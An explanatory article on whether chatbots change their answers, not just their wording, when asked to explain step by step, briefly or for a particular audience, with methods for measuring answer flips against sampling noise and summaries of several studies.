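# Do Chatbots Give the Same Answer When Asked to Explain It Differently?

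## What a chatbot does when asked to explain in a certain way

A chatbot is a program that replies in ordinary language to what a person types. The replies come from a language model, which is a neural network that a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has trained on very large amounts of text. Users often tell a chatbot how to explain something, such as step by step, in one sentence, at an expert's level or in words a child would understand. Each of these is an explanation mode, and people who switch between modes usually assume that only the wording will change.

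If a user asks a chatbot to explain in steps why the sky is blue, it might say that sunlight contains all colours, that air molecules scatter short wavelengths more than long ones, and that scattered blue light therefore reaches the eye from every direction. If asked for one sentence, it might say that air scatters blue light more than red. For an expert, it might use the term Rayleigh scattering, give the law that relates the strength of the scattering to wavelength, and mention why the sky is not violet. For a child, it might say that sunlight is a mix of colours and that air bounces the blue part around the most.

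In all four replies, the answer is the claim that air scatters blue light more strongly than red. The presentation is everything that can change without changing the answer, such as length, order, vocabulary and tone.

It is not always clear whether a different explanation is also a different answer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) contains three replies to this same question, which GPT-5 wrote at three length settings. All three name Rayleigh scattering. The middle one adds that scattering strength is roughly proportional to one over the fourth power of the wavelength. The longest one leaves that law out, although it mentions polarised sunglasses and the sky on Mars. The omission makes no important difference to a curious reader, but someone who wanted to know how much more strongly air scatters light of 450 nanometres than light of 650 could work it out from the middle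 reply (about 4.4 times) and not from the longest. What counts as the answer depends on what the question was for, so anyone who wants to count changed answers has to decide that first.

### How a model writes a reply

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. For a prompt *x* and a reply made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the probability of the whole reply is the product of the steps:

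P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

A chatbot asked for a shorter or simpler explanation generates a new one rather than editing a finished text in storage, though the network's internal activations may already carry information about what comes later in the reply.

The random draw is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how much it affects the reply. The software raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescales the results so they add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30% at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of about 84% and 16% at 0.5. Near zero, the software almost always picks the more likely token. At ordinary temperatures, the same prompt can produce different replies on different runs, and sometimes different answers. Developers can reduce this variation,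 called sampling noise, on some models by lowering the temperature, but OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells them to remove that setting from any request in which the model reasons before replying. GPT-6 Astra always reasons first, so developers cannot set its temperature.

A small demonstration in OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* illustrates the point about storage. OpenAI asked GPT-5 mini three times for a poem about a boy and his first dog, each time with a different length setting. In the shortest poem the boy finds the dog behind a shed, in the next he finds it in a cardboard box, and in the longest the two stand together on a porch. The poems differ in content as well as length. Since OpenAI printed only one poem for each setting, a reader cannot tell which differences the setting caused and which came from random sampling.

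### Four routes from the request to the answer

Every token probability depends on the whole prompt, including instructions such as "in one sentence" or "for an expert", so these instructions affect the answer from the first token. If a model gives one option a 52% probability and another 48%, a slight shift can reverse which is more likely, even when the added words have no bearing on the question.

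**Text written before the answer feeds into it.** An explanation that comes first becomes input for the answer that follows. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, includes a sample question about the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both. The model divides repeatedly and keeps the remainders:

- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
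- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The answer is 21, the last nonzero remainder. Because 147 and 21 are already written down, each line takes only one easy division. A model that has to answer immediately must reach 21 without written intermediate results. Written steps also carry errors forward. If the model had written 157 instead of 147 in the first line, correct arithmetic from there would have given 1.

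A formula shows where the mode enters. Write *m* for the mode, *a* for the answer and *r* for whatever text the model writes before the answer. Then

P(*a* | *x*, *m*) = Σ P(*r* | *x*, *m*) × P(*a* | *x*, *m*, *r*),

where the sum runs over all the texts *r* that the model might write. The mode appears in both factors. It affects which explanations the model tends to write, and it affects which answer tends to follow a given explanation. In an answer-first reply, one that states the answer before the explanation, *r* is empty and the mode can act only through the prompt. The explanation then comes too late to change the answer above it, although the model may still contradict or correct itself further down. An explanation-first reply, with the order reversed, leaves both paths open.

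**A length limit forces omissions**, and the omitted part may be essential to the answer. If the full reply to a question about a medicine is "yes, unless you have kidney disease", shortening it to "yes" changes the recommendation for a reader with kidney disease. A model asked to be brief can choose what to leave out, but a cap on the number of tokens doesn't give it that choice. Google's *Gemini thinking*, the equivalent guide for the Gemini models, describes such a cap as a hard cutoff that does not change how much the model reasons. If the model reaches the cap while it is still reasoning, the user gets a truncated or empty reply. Because a cap removes the end of a reply, one that gives the explanation first can lose the answer.

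**A stated audience changes what is worth including.** School texts commonly list three states of matter: solid, liquid and gas. A physicist would add plasma and several others. A chatbot that tells a child "three" and an expert "at least four" has given different answers to the same question, but both may suit their readers. In its GPT-6 guide, OpenAI suggests that developers instruct the model to match its writing to the background knowledge implied by the user's prompt, so a chatbot may adjust its answer even when the user doesn't name an audience.

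Asking a chatbot to explain something in a certain way usually changes several things at once, any of which could affect the answer. For example, "Explain it to a child" alters the input, names an audience and tends to shorten the reply. If the answer changes, it is not possible to tell from the change alone which of these caused it.

### Reasoning, explanation and faithfulness

A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. The three divisions above are an example. When a user asks for a step-by-step explanation and the model puts the steps first, the chain of thought is the first part of the visible reply.

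Hidden reasoning is a chain of thought that the model produces before its reply. The user sees only a summary of it or nothing at all. OpenAI and Anthropic both withhold the raw text, and Anthropic has a different model write the summaries. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, hidden reasoning usually runs from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. This text counts as part of *r* in the formula above, so a reply that seems to start with the answer may follow a long derivation. In Anthropic's sample output for the divisor question, the summary of the hidden reasoning reaches 21 before the visible reply begins, and the reply then sets out the same method again as if from the start.

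A self-explanation is a model's account of why it gave an answer, such as "I chose this option because the second study was larger." A statement like "air scatters blue light most" instead explains the subject, in this case the sky. The two kinds of explanation are easy to confuse because users read a worked solution both as a proof and as a record of how the model reached its answer.

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what determined the answer. An explanation can contain correct reasoning and still be unfaithful. For example, a model might recall from its training data that the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21, then write out the three divisions as its explanation. The divisions would be correct, but they wouldn't be how the model got 21. An explanation can also be faithful but wrong, if the model writes down a mistaken step that did produce its answer.

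Asking a chatbot for steps is also different from asking to see its hidden reasoning. Anthropic warns that several current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, may refuse a prompt that tries to get them to include their internal reasoning in the reply. When users ask these models to explain step by step, they get steps that the model wrote for the reply.

### The controls on offer

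The oldest way to control how a chatbot explains something is to ask in the prompt, and this works on any chatbot. The other controls are settings that developers choose when they build a product on a model. Users of that product get the developer's settings, except for any the app lets them change.

OpenAI introduced a verbosity setting with GPT-5 in August 2025. It can be low, medium or high, and it influences the default length of replies. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with GPT-5* distinguishes it from reasoning effort, a separate setting for how much the model reasons before it replies. According to OpenAI, explicit requests take priority over verbosity, so a user who asks for a five-paragraph essay should get five paragraphs at any level, though the paragraphs may be longer or shorter. The company's help page on response length says verbosity influences detail but sets no hard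 limit.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* also concludes that the verbosity setting changes length and depth "while preserving correctness and reasoning quality". The evidence is a request for a Python program that sorts a million random numbers, which GPT-5 mini answered once at each of three levels. The low setting produced a plain script that draws new numbers on every run. The medium-setting program fixes the random seed, so every run sorts the same numbers, and then checks the result. The high-setting program has command-line options and a choice of two sorting methods. The replies used 575, 943 and 2,381 output tokens, including hidden reasoning. All three programs sort the numbers, so in that sense the answer stayed the same, but they behave differently. Three single runs are also weak evidence for a general claim about correctness.

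Anthropic's *Effort* instead describes a single setting that applies to every token, hidden or visible. In practice, with some models it mostly affects the hidden tokens. It barely changes the length of replies on Claude Fable 5.2 and does not reliably shorten them on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic tells developers to ask for the length they want in the prompt. A separate thinking switch controls whether the model reasons before replying, and developers can no longer turn it off on many newer models. The table gives the settings that the three companies document for five current models.

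| Model | Effort or thinking levels | Default | Can developers turn reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (OpenAI) | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high | No |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | Yes, at high effort or below |
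| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | low, medium, high | medium | No such level |

A chatbot may still put reasoning-style text in its visible reply after a developer turns reasoning off. Google Cloud says this can happen with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, when a developer sets its thinking budget to zero.

Asking for a short reply does not necessarily shorten the reasoning behind it. A user who requests one sentence may get it after the model generates thousands of hidden tokens, or none, because these models also adjust their reasoning to how hard the request seems. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* states that at low and medium effort Claude may skip thinking on simple queries. The same prompt can therefore lead to quite different computations in two chatbots.

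When a user asks for a different kind of explanation, does the chatbot's answer change more often than it would if the user asked the same thing twice? What would either result show about whether the explanation and the answer come from the same process?

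## Measuring whether the answer changed or only the wording

Two replies in different explanation modes almost always differ in wording. To find out whether the answer differs too, and whether the mode is responsible, an experimenter can take five steps:

1. Choose a question and keep its text the same throughout.
2. Add a request for each mode, such as "explain step by step" or "answer in one sentence", and change nothing else about the model or its settings.
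3. Run each prompt many times, in a new conversation each time.
4. Extract the answer from each reply and ignore the rest.
5. Compare answers between the two modes, and also between runs of the same mode.

Cross-mode agreement is the share of questions for which a model gives the same answer in both modes. A question for which the answers differ is a flip. If a model gives the same answer in both modes for 85 of 100 questions, its cross-mode agreement is 85% and its flip rate is 15%.

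### Equal accuracy can hide flips

Many experiments compare only how many questions a model gets right in each mode, which doesn't show how many answers flipped. Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 70 right in each mode. If these are the same 70 questions, no answers flipped. But the model could also get 40 right in both modes, another 30 right only in the first, and the last 30 right only in the second. Accuracy would still be 70% in each mode, even though 60 answers flipped.

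In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave models facts about people standing in a line, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asked whether one person was in front of another. They then restated some of the facts the other way round ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffled them. GPT-5-mini got 70.0% of the original questions right and 72.0% of the restated ones, but in 32.9% of the pairs it got only one version right. It was right only on the original in 278 pairs and only on the restated version in 314, so most of the changes cancelled out in the averages. Jiang and Zhai varied the wording of the facts rather than the explanation mode, but comparing average accuracy across explanation modes can miss changed answers in the same way.

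If a question has more than two possible answers, checking only whether each answer is right or wrong also misses any change from one wrong answer to another.

### Subtracting the sampling noise

Some flips would happen even if the user sent the same prompt twice. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the model gives answer *i* in one mode, and *q*ᵢ the probability that it gives answer *i* in the other. Two independent runs, one in each mode, agree with probability Σ *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ, so

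cross-mode disagreement = 1 − Σ *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ.

Two runs in the first mode disagree with probability 1 − Σ *p*ᵢ², and two runs in the second with probability 1 − Σ *q*ᵢ². The average of these is the sampling noise. Subtracting it from the cross-mode disagreement leaves

excess disagreement = ½ Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)².

For example, suppose a user asks whether a tomato is a fruit or a vegetable. In step-by-step mode the model answers "fruit" 80% of the time and "vegetable" 20%, and in one-sentence mode it answers them 60% and 40% of the time. The modes agree with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, so they disagree 44% of the time. But two step-by-step runs disagree 32% of the time and two one-sentence runs 48%, which averages to 40%. Disagreement between the modes is only 4 percentage points higher than this average, so the 44% figure alone would greatly overstate the effect of the mode.

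Because the formula squares the differences, a shift of 20 percentage points produces an excess of only 4 percentage points. If the model switched from always saying "fruit" to always saying "vegetable", the excess would be 100%. The excess is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The experimenter has to calculate it separately for each question and then average the results, since opposite shifts on two questions would cancel if the answers were pooled first.

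Experimenters need to repeat the prompts in both modes because one may be noisier than the other. In the tomato example, an experimenter who repeated only the step-by-step prompt would subtract 32% and report 12% excess disagreement, while repeating only the one-sentence prompt would give minus 4%. Jiang and Zhai repeated only the original prompt. GPT-5-mini agreed with itself on 75.1% of pairs in those repeats and on 67.1% across the two wordings. That suggests about 8 points of excess disagreement, but the restated prompt could be more or less noisy. A housing-survey experiment on whether the answer comes before or after the explanation has no repeat-run baseline.

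A few repeats of a single question are not enough to estimate the excess reliably. Suppose ten runs per mode happen to split exactly 8 to 2 in one mode and 6 to 4 in the other. Of the 100 cross-mode pairs, 44 disagree. Within the modes, 16 of 45 pairs disagree in the first and 24 of 45 in the second, an average of 44.4%. The estimated excess is 44% minus 44.4%, slightly below zero, although the true figure in the example is 4%. Averaging over many questions reduces this error.

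### What temperature zero does and does not remove

Some experimenters set the temperature to zero to avoid sampling noise. This removes the random draw, but the probabilities can still vary slightly from run to run.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited digits. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250 instead of 1253.4, so the order in which a chip adds a list of numbers can affect the total. A server usually processes several users' requests in a batch, and the batch's size can change the order of the additions. As a result, the same prompt may get slightly different probabilities when the server is busy. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is most likely, and the rest of the reply then follows from a different token.

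Commercial services often return different text when sent the same prompt again. In one test, *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) repeatedly sent 49 short prompts to 14 deployments, with temperature set to zero wherever the provider accepted it. Only three deployments returned identical text every time within a day. Nine others changed their output on 48 or all 49 prompts.

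Differently worded responses can give the same answer, so in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) measured agreement on both the raw text and the extracted answers. They ran five models ten times on eight tasks with settings that should have made the output repeatable, but accuracy still varied by up to 15% between runs.

Developers cannot set the temperature of many reasoning models, such as GPT-6 Astra. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), DeepSeek's interface accepts a temperature value for its reasoning model but ignores it. Two runs of DeepSeek's R1 at a nominal temperature of zero gave the same correct answer but different derivations. A model with a temperature setting is also not always more consistent than one without it. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers at temperature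 zero were no more consistent than those of nine models that offered no temperature control.

Even if temperature zero worked perfectly, it would measure something different from what users experience. If a model answers a question with a single token, and "yes" has a probability of 52% in one mode and 48% in the other, the answer flips every time at temperature zero. At temperature 1, the excess disagreement is only 0.16 percentage points. In the tomato example, "fruit" is the more likely answer in both modes, so temperature zero would show no flip despite the 20-point shift. Repeated runs at the chatbot's normal settings give a better estimate of how often its users would see a change.

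### Flips in a real comparison

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen 3 models as judges. The models picked the better of two replies to a prompt, either directly or after writing out their reasoning ("thinking"). The prompts came from RewardBench, a benchmark that labels one reply in each pair as better. The thinking switch is a developer setting, not an explanation mode, but the results show how to get a flip rate from a table of right and wrong answers. The last two columns below are calculated from the other four.

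| Category | Both right | Both wrong | Only non-thinking right | Only thinking right | Accuracy gap | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.43% | 2.10% | 1.82% | 2.66% | 0.84 points | 4.48% |
| Chat Hard | 56.26% | 17.25% | 3.96% | 22.53% | 18.57 points | 26.49% |
| Safety | 81.54% | 9.60% | 2.70% | 6.15% | 3.45 points | 8.85% |
| Reasoning | 79.85% | 1.86% | 1.72% | 16.58% | 14.86 points | 18.30% |

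In the reasoning category, the non-thinking judge is right on 79.85 + 1.72 = 81.57% of items and the thinking judge on 79.85 + 16.58 = 96.43%, a gap of 14.86 points. The flip rate, the share of items on which only one judge is right, is 1.72 + 16.58 = 18.30%.

That sum gives the full flip rate only if there are just two possible verdicts. Each judge here has to choose A or B, so when both are wrong, they must have picked the same reply. The exceptions are outputs without a readable verdict, which make up less than 1% in every category for the largest model (4 billion parameters) but up to about 14% for the smallest.

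The overlap table doesn't include the model's name. In three categories, its accuracies are within 0.15 points of those Jayarao and colleagues report for the largest model. The exception is reasoning, where the non-thinking judge's accuracy is 81.57% in the table but 77.06% in their main results. If the lower number is right, the gap is about 19 points, and the flip rate must be at least as large.

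There is no repeat-run baseline for these flips either. Both judges sampled their output, at a temperature of 0.7 without thinking and 0.6 with it, so some of the 18.30% is probably noise. But if thinking made no difference, the items that only one judge got right would divide about evenly between the two, and the actual split of 16.58% to 1.72% is far too uneven for that. In the chat category the split is 2.66% to 1.82%, so noise could account for much more of it.

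The direct verdicts on reasoning items were also sensitive to the order of the two replies. When Jayarao and colleagues swapped that order, the largest model kept its verdict 76.44% of the time without thinking, compared with 96.40% with thinking.

### Extra words can change an answer by themselves

*The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) measures how much irrelevant words affect answers. The researchers placed about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. They asked each question 20 times without the extra text and twice with each of ten different texts, all at a temperature of 1.

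Average accuracy barely moved for most models. GPT-4.1 scored 78.0% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, without the extra words, and the average change with them was 0.0 points. Zhang and colleagues also averaged the size of the change in each question's success rate, ignoring direction. This measure, which they call average instability, was 6.5 points for GPT-4.1.

To find out how much of this was noise, they resampled the runs without extra text to simulate experiments in which the text had no effect. The simulations gave an instability of 2.2 points, and subtracting this leaves 4.3 points. The changes were also concentrated on a few questions. On the tenth of questions where GPT-4.1's success rate fell most, the average drop was 19.7 points after the same kind of correction.

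In these runs, Zhang and colleagues asked for an answer with a brief explanation. They repeated the experiment asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step, a rare comparison of two requests that ordinary users might make. Each cell gives the brief-explanation result first and the step-by-step result second.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without extra words (%) | Average change (points) | Instability (points) | Drop in worst-hit tenth (points) |
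|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 78.0 / 81.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 4.3 / 1.3 | 19.7 / 6.4 |
| GPQA | 57.3 / 64.1 | −0.9 / +1.4 | 5.6 / 2.3 | 22.7 / 3.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.8 / 4.6 | −0.2 / −0.3 | 1.0 / 0.8 | 5.4 / 4.8 |
| SimpleQA | 30.4 / 32.2 | −0.7 / −0.3 | 3.1 / 1.7 | 11.8 / 7.6 |

Step-by-step answers were less sensitive than brief ones to the irrelevant words on all four benchmarks. The improvement was small on Humanity's Last Exam, but GPT-4.1 got so few of those questions right that its accuracy had little room to fall. Each instability figure compares answers in the same mode with and without the extra words, so the table does not show how often the brief and step-by-step answers differed.

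Instability and flip rates also measure different things, so their figures are not directly comparable. If the chance of a correct answer drops from 80% to 60%, instability is 20 points, but excess disagreement on right versus wrong is 4%.

Even ten tokens of made-up words had some effect, so a change in the answer after "explain step by step" could come from that particular phrase instead of the kind of explanation it asks for. One way to separate these causes is to use several wordings of the request for each kind of explanation. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) describes such a design for questions about H5N1 bird flu, with five versions of a chain-of-thought prompt and 30 runs of the same prompt as a baseline.

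### Finding the answer in free text

*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) calls comparing answers to multiple-choice questions trivial because each answer is one letter. The comparison still requires care if the reply includes an explanation. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 had to compute 22 / 2 + 9. It first gave option A, which was 19, then calculated 20 and ended by choosing option H. A program that reads the first letter would wrongly record A instead of H. Zhang and colleagues told their grader to record the reply's final choice, or none if the reply still asserts more than one option at the end.

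Open questions need more rules, and the rules can determine the result. The earlier answer about a medicine, "yes, unless you have kidney disease", is an example. Suppose a chatbot always mentions the exception in step-by-step mode but does so only half the time in brief mode. A grader who records only yes or no will find no disagreement. The stricter count, which is the useful one for a patient, treats "yes" and "yes, with the exception" as separate answers. Cross-mode disagreement is then 50%, the noise is 25% and the excess is 25%.

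Omitting a fact is also different from denying it. A brief reply can leave out kidney disease without stating that the medicine is safe for people who have it. The experimenter could ask a follow-up question, but the first reply would then be part of the prompt and might affect the model's answer.

Hedges and refusals raise a similar problem. "Probably yes" may count as the same answer as "yes" in a quiz, but not in a decision about surgery. For open questions, Zhang and colleagues count a reply as incorrect if it doesn't commit to a single answer. This is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but it hides a change from a wrong answer to a refusal. An experimenter who wants to count flips can make refusal a separate category, and the formula for excess disagreement works with any number of categories.

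Another approach compares the meaning of whole replies without using categories. The H5N1 study converts each reply into a list of numbers and calculates how similar the lists are. This score reflects both the presentation and the answer, so it can be high for two long replies that differ only in a crucial "not", and low for an expert explanation and a child's version that give the same answer.

Researchers often use another language model as the grader, which adds errors of its own. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two reruns of an identical grader at temperature zero gave the same outcome label 96.7% and 93.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement from 1 for perfect to 0 for what chance would produce, was 0.95 and 0.91 for the reruns but 0.68 when the grader's instructions were reworded.

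Longer answers are harder to grade consistently. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 marked answers to short curriculum questions almost identically across runs at temperature zero. When it marked 60 essay scripts six times each, no script got the same total every time. The model ranked the essays in a similar order from run to run (a correlation of about 0.85), but its rankings barely correlated with the human markers' (about 0.1).

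Random grading errors tend to hide flips caused by the mode. If a grader randomly mislabels 5% of two-way answers, disagreement rises both within and between modes, and the measured excess of between-mode disagreement over within-mode disagreement falls to 81% of its true value. Errors that depend on the mode are more serious because subtracting the noise does not remove them.

Length is the most obvious source of such errors, since step-by-step replies are usually longer than brief ones. Jayarao and colleagues had a model pad the worse reply in each pair and then checked whether the judge kept its verdict. The largest Qwen judge kept its verdict 73.86% of the time on average without thinking and 83.48% with thinking. On the harder chat questions, those rates fell to 59.45% and 71.89%. A grader with this weakness could mark a step-by-step reply right and a brief reply wrong when both give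 the same wrong answer.

As a precaution, researchers can extract the answer first and give the grader only that, without the explanation or the name of the mode. Extraction can also fail, particularly when an exception to the answer appears several paragraphs after it, so people should check a sample of replies from each mode. The Phare benchmark, which includes tests that ask for short answers, also has a check on its graders.

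## Requests for step-by-step explanations

When a user asks for steps, writing them can help the model find the answer. A language model computes each token by passing the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, each of which can use the results of the layers below it. After the last layer, the model has to produce a token. A calculation doesn't fit into a single pass if each stage depends on the one before and there are more stages than the stack can handle.

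Suppose a shop receives 17 boxes of 24 pens, throws away 39 faulty pens and packs the rest in bags of 9. How many bags does it fill?

- 17 × 24 = 408
- 408 − 39 = 369
- 369 ÷ 9 = 41

The subtraction uses the result of the multiplication, and the division uses the result of the subtraction. If the model writes down 408 and 369, each line requires only one operation, as in the earlier divisor example.

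*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives a mathematical version of this argument for transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots. Without written steps, a transformer's number of layers limits how many operations it can do in sequence. With *T* written steps, it can do about *T*. The proof relies on widely accepted but unproven conjectures about which problems are hard to compute. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that steps add little power if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but add real power if it grows in proportion to the length. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that is roughly the difference between ten steps and a thousand.

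These proofs are about what a network could compute, and a trained model may do less. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested three small models that have no hidden reasoning. The models answered the same questions both directly, usually within 32 tokens, and with written steps. On GSM8K, school word problems that take two to eight steps, writing the steps raised accuracy from 23.1% to 91.1% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, from 13.8% to 73.6% for Llama 3.1, and from 39.9% to 93.8% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen. On MMLU and the school science questions of ARC-Challenge, where most questions call for a fact, gains ranged from 0 to 4.6 points.

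Many answers still changed on those two benchmarks. Kurtulush counted the questions that each model got right in only one mode. The last column below shows the sum of these counts divided by the 800 questions in each test.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, with steps | Right only with steps | Right only when direct | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 74.1% | 78.7% | 80 | 44 | 15.5% |
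| Llama 8B, MMLU | 68.8% | 71.3% | 84 | 61 | 18.1% |
| Qwen 32B, MMLU | 82.0% | 84.4% | 46 | 27 | 9.1% |
| Qwen 7B, ARC | 90.5% | 90.5% | 39 | 39 | 9.8% |
| Llama 8B, ARC | 82.2% | 85.5% | 61 | 38 | 12.4% |
| Qwen 32B, ARC | 94.5% | 95.2% | 20 | 14 | 4.3% |

The smaller Qwen model had the same accuracy on ARC in both modes, although 78 of its answers changed between right and wrong. The actual flip rates are probably a little higher than the table shows, because the counts leave out changes from one wrong option to another. Kurtulush ran the models at temperature zero, so sampling noise should be small, but rounding can still change the answer when two options are nearly tied.

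### Facts a model has to recall

Some questions require no calculation, such as what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the US National Inventors Hall of Fame. A model either recalls the year or it doesn't, so breaking the question into steps shouldn't help.

Reasoning before answering can change a chatbot's answer. In *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked a question whose correct answer was 2018. It answered 2019 with reasoning switched off and 2018 with it on. The researchers switched reasoning on through a developer setting instead of asking for steps, but their experiments suggest two ways any text before an answer might help.

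One possible explanation for why step-by-step reasoning improves accuracy is that the extra tokens give the network more computation, regardless of their content. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions, was 26.2% with this filler and 20.6% with no reasoning. Very long filler helped less than filler of moderate length.

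The model can also write down related facts that make the right one easier to retrieve. Gemini answered incorrectly when asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning. It answered correctly when it listed the kings first, and also when the researchers turned reasoning off and gave it the list with the answer removed.

False facts in the reasoning made correct answers less likely. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact Gekhman and colleagues could check in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions probably cause more errors in both the reasoning and the answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared replies to the same question.

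*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it already stores. If the model never learned when Pennington entered the Hall of Fame, it can't recall the year by working through steps, though it may still guess correctly or infer the answer from other facts. In the pen problem, by contrast, the model can work out 41 without having seen the question before.

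### Asking for a complete explanation

*Wrong and More Confident* tested conditions closer to ordinary use than a 32-token answer limit. It used 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer. Half of the prompts ended with the sentence "Provide a complete explanation." and the other half omitted it. Each problem also had a second version that included an irrelevant but plausible passage about economics.

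Each problem had four prompts. Thirty-eight models answered each prompt five times, in separate conversations and with their default reasoning behaviour. Of the 45,600 planned replies, 45,402 received a score, and the rest hit a length limit or returned an error. Another language model graded most of the replies, and a fixed rule graded some short answers. A second grader checked a sample of the answers and agreed on 97.6% of them.

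| Prompt | Correct answers | Replies with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Original problem, no request | 55.2% | 61.2% |
| Original problem, explanation requested | 62.2% | 93.2% |
| Irrelevant passage, no request | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| Irrelevant passage, explanation requested | 49.1% | 92.4% |

Asking for a step-by-step explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.2 percentage points across both versions of the problems (standard error 1.6; 95% confidence interval about 3 to 9 points). The estimated gain on the original problems alone was 6.9 points.

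Asking for a step-by-step explanation did not detectably reduce the harm from the irrelevant passage. Zhang and colleagues, however, had found that GPT-4.1 was less sensitive to made-up words when it answered step by step. The results may differ because a passage about economics looks like part of the problem, so a model may use it in its steps.

The experiment doesn't compare explaining with silence. Across both versions, 58.3% of replies contained an explanation that nobody had asked for, compared with 92.8% when the prompt requested one. The request therefore added an explanation to about 34.5 of every 100 replies. If those added explanations caused the whole gain, the effect of each one was

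0.062 / 0.345 ≈ 0.18,

or 18 percentage points. This calculation assumes that the request never removes an explanation, and that it affects accuracy only by adding explanations to replies that would otherwise have had none.

The second assumption is doubtful because the request may also make a model write a more careful explanation where it would otherwise have written a short one. If half of the gain came from this, the effect per added explanation would be 9 points instead of 18. Explanations written after the answer can't have improved it, but the figures don't separate them from explanations written before it.

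Hidden reasoning further complicates the count. When asked for a complete explanation in pilot runs, GPT-5.5 often generated several hundred hidden tokens and then replied with a single word or number. The grader recorded these replies as containing no explanation. Among models that reason by default, the request increased total output by about 10%, but the estimated 3% rise in hidden reasoning was too small to distinguish from zero.

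The five runs per prompt are enough to calculate excess disagreement, but the published results give accuracy and a consistency score instead. On the original problems, that score works out to about 0.7 answer changes per set of five runs without the request and about 0.6 with it. Anyone who ran each prompt once and compared the answers would therefore see many changed answers that the request hadn't caused.

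### "Think step by step"

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested the best-known request for steps, "Think step by step." The researchers gave eight models 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice benchmark. They ran every question 25 times with each of three prompts: one with that instruction, one telling the model to answer directly without any explanation or thinking, and one with no added instruction.

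Asking for steps improved average accuracy over the direct prompt for all five models without built-in reasoning. The gains ranged from 4.4% for GPT-4o mini, which was not statistically significant, to 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Meincke and colleagues also counted the questions that a model got right in all 25 runs. By this measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10.1% when asked for steps, but Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by 17.2%. A small loss of reliability on easy questions can cause such a drop. A model with a 99% chance of getting a question right has a 78% chance of getting it right 25 times in a row, but only a 28% chance if its accuracy per run falls to 95%. The average score can still rise if the model improves a lot on hard questions. Asking for steps can therefore slightly increase the risk of a wrong answer for someone who asks an easy question once.

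People don't normally use the direct prompt with a chatbot. With no instruction, most of the models wrote brief reasoning before they answered, much as the models in the economics experiment often explained their answers without being asked. A user who adds "think step by step" to an ordinary question may get a longer version of what the chatbot would have written anyway.

The Wharton test also covered models that reason before they reply. Asking them for a step-by-step explanation raised average accuracy by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, but lowered it by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Replies took 20–80% longer.

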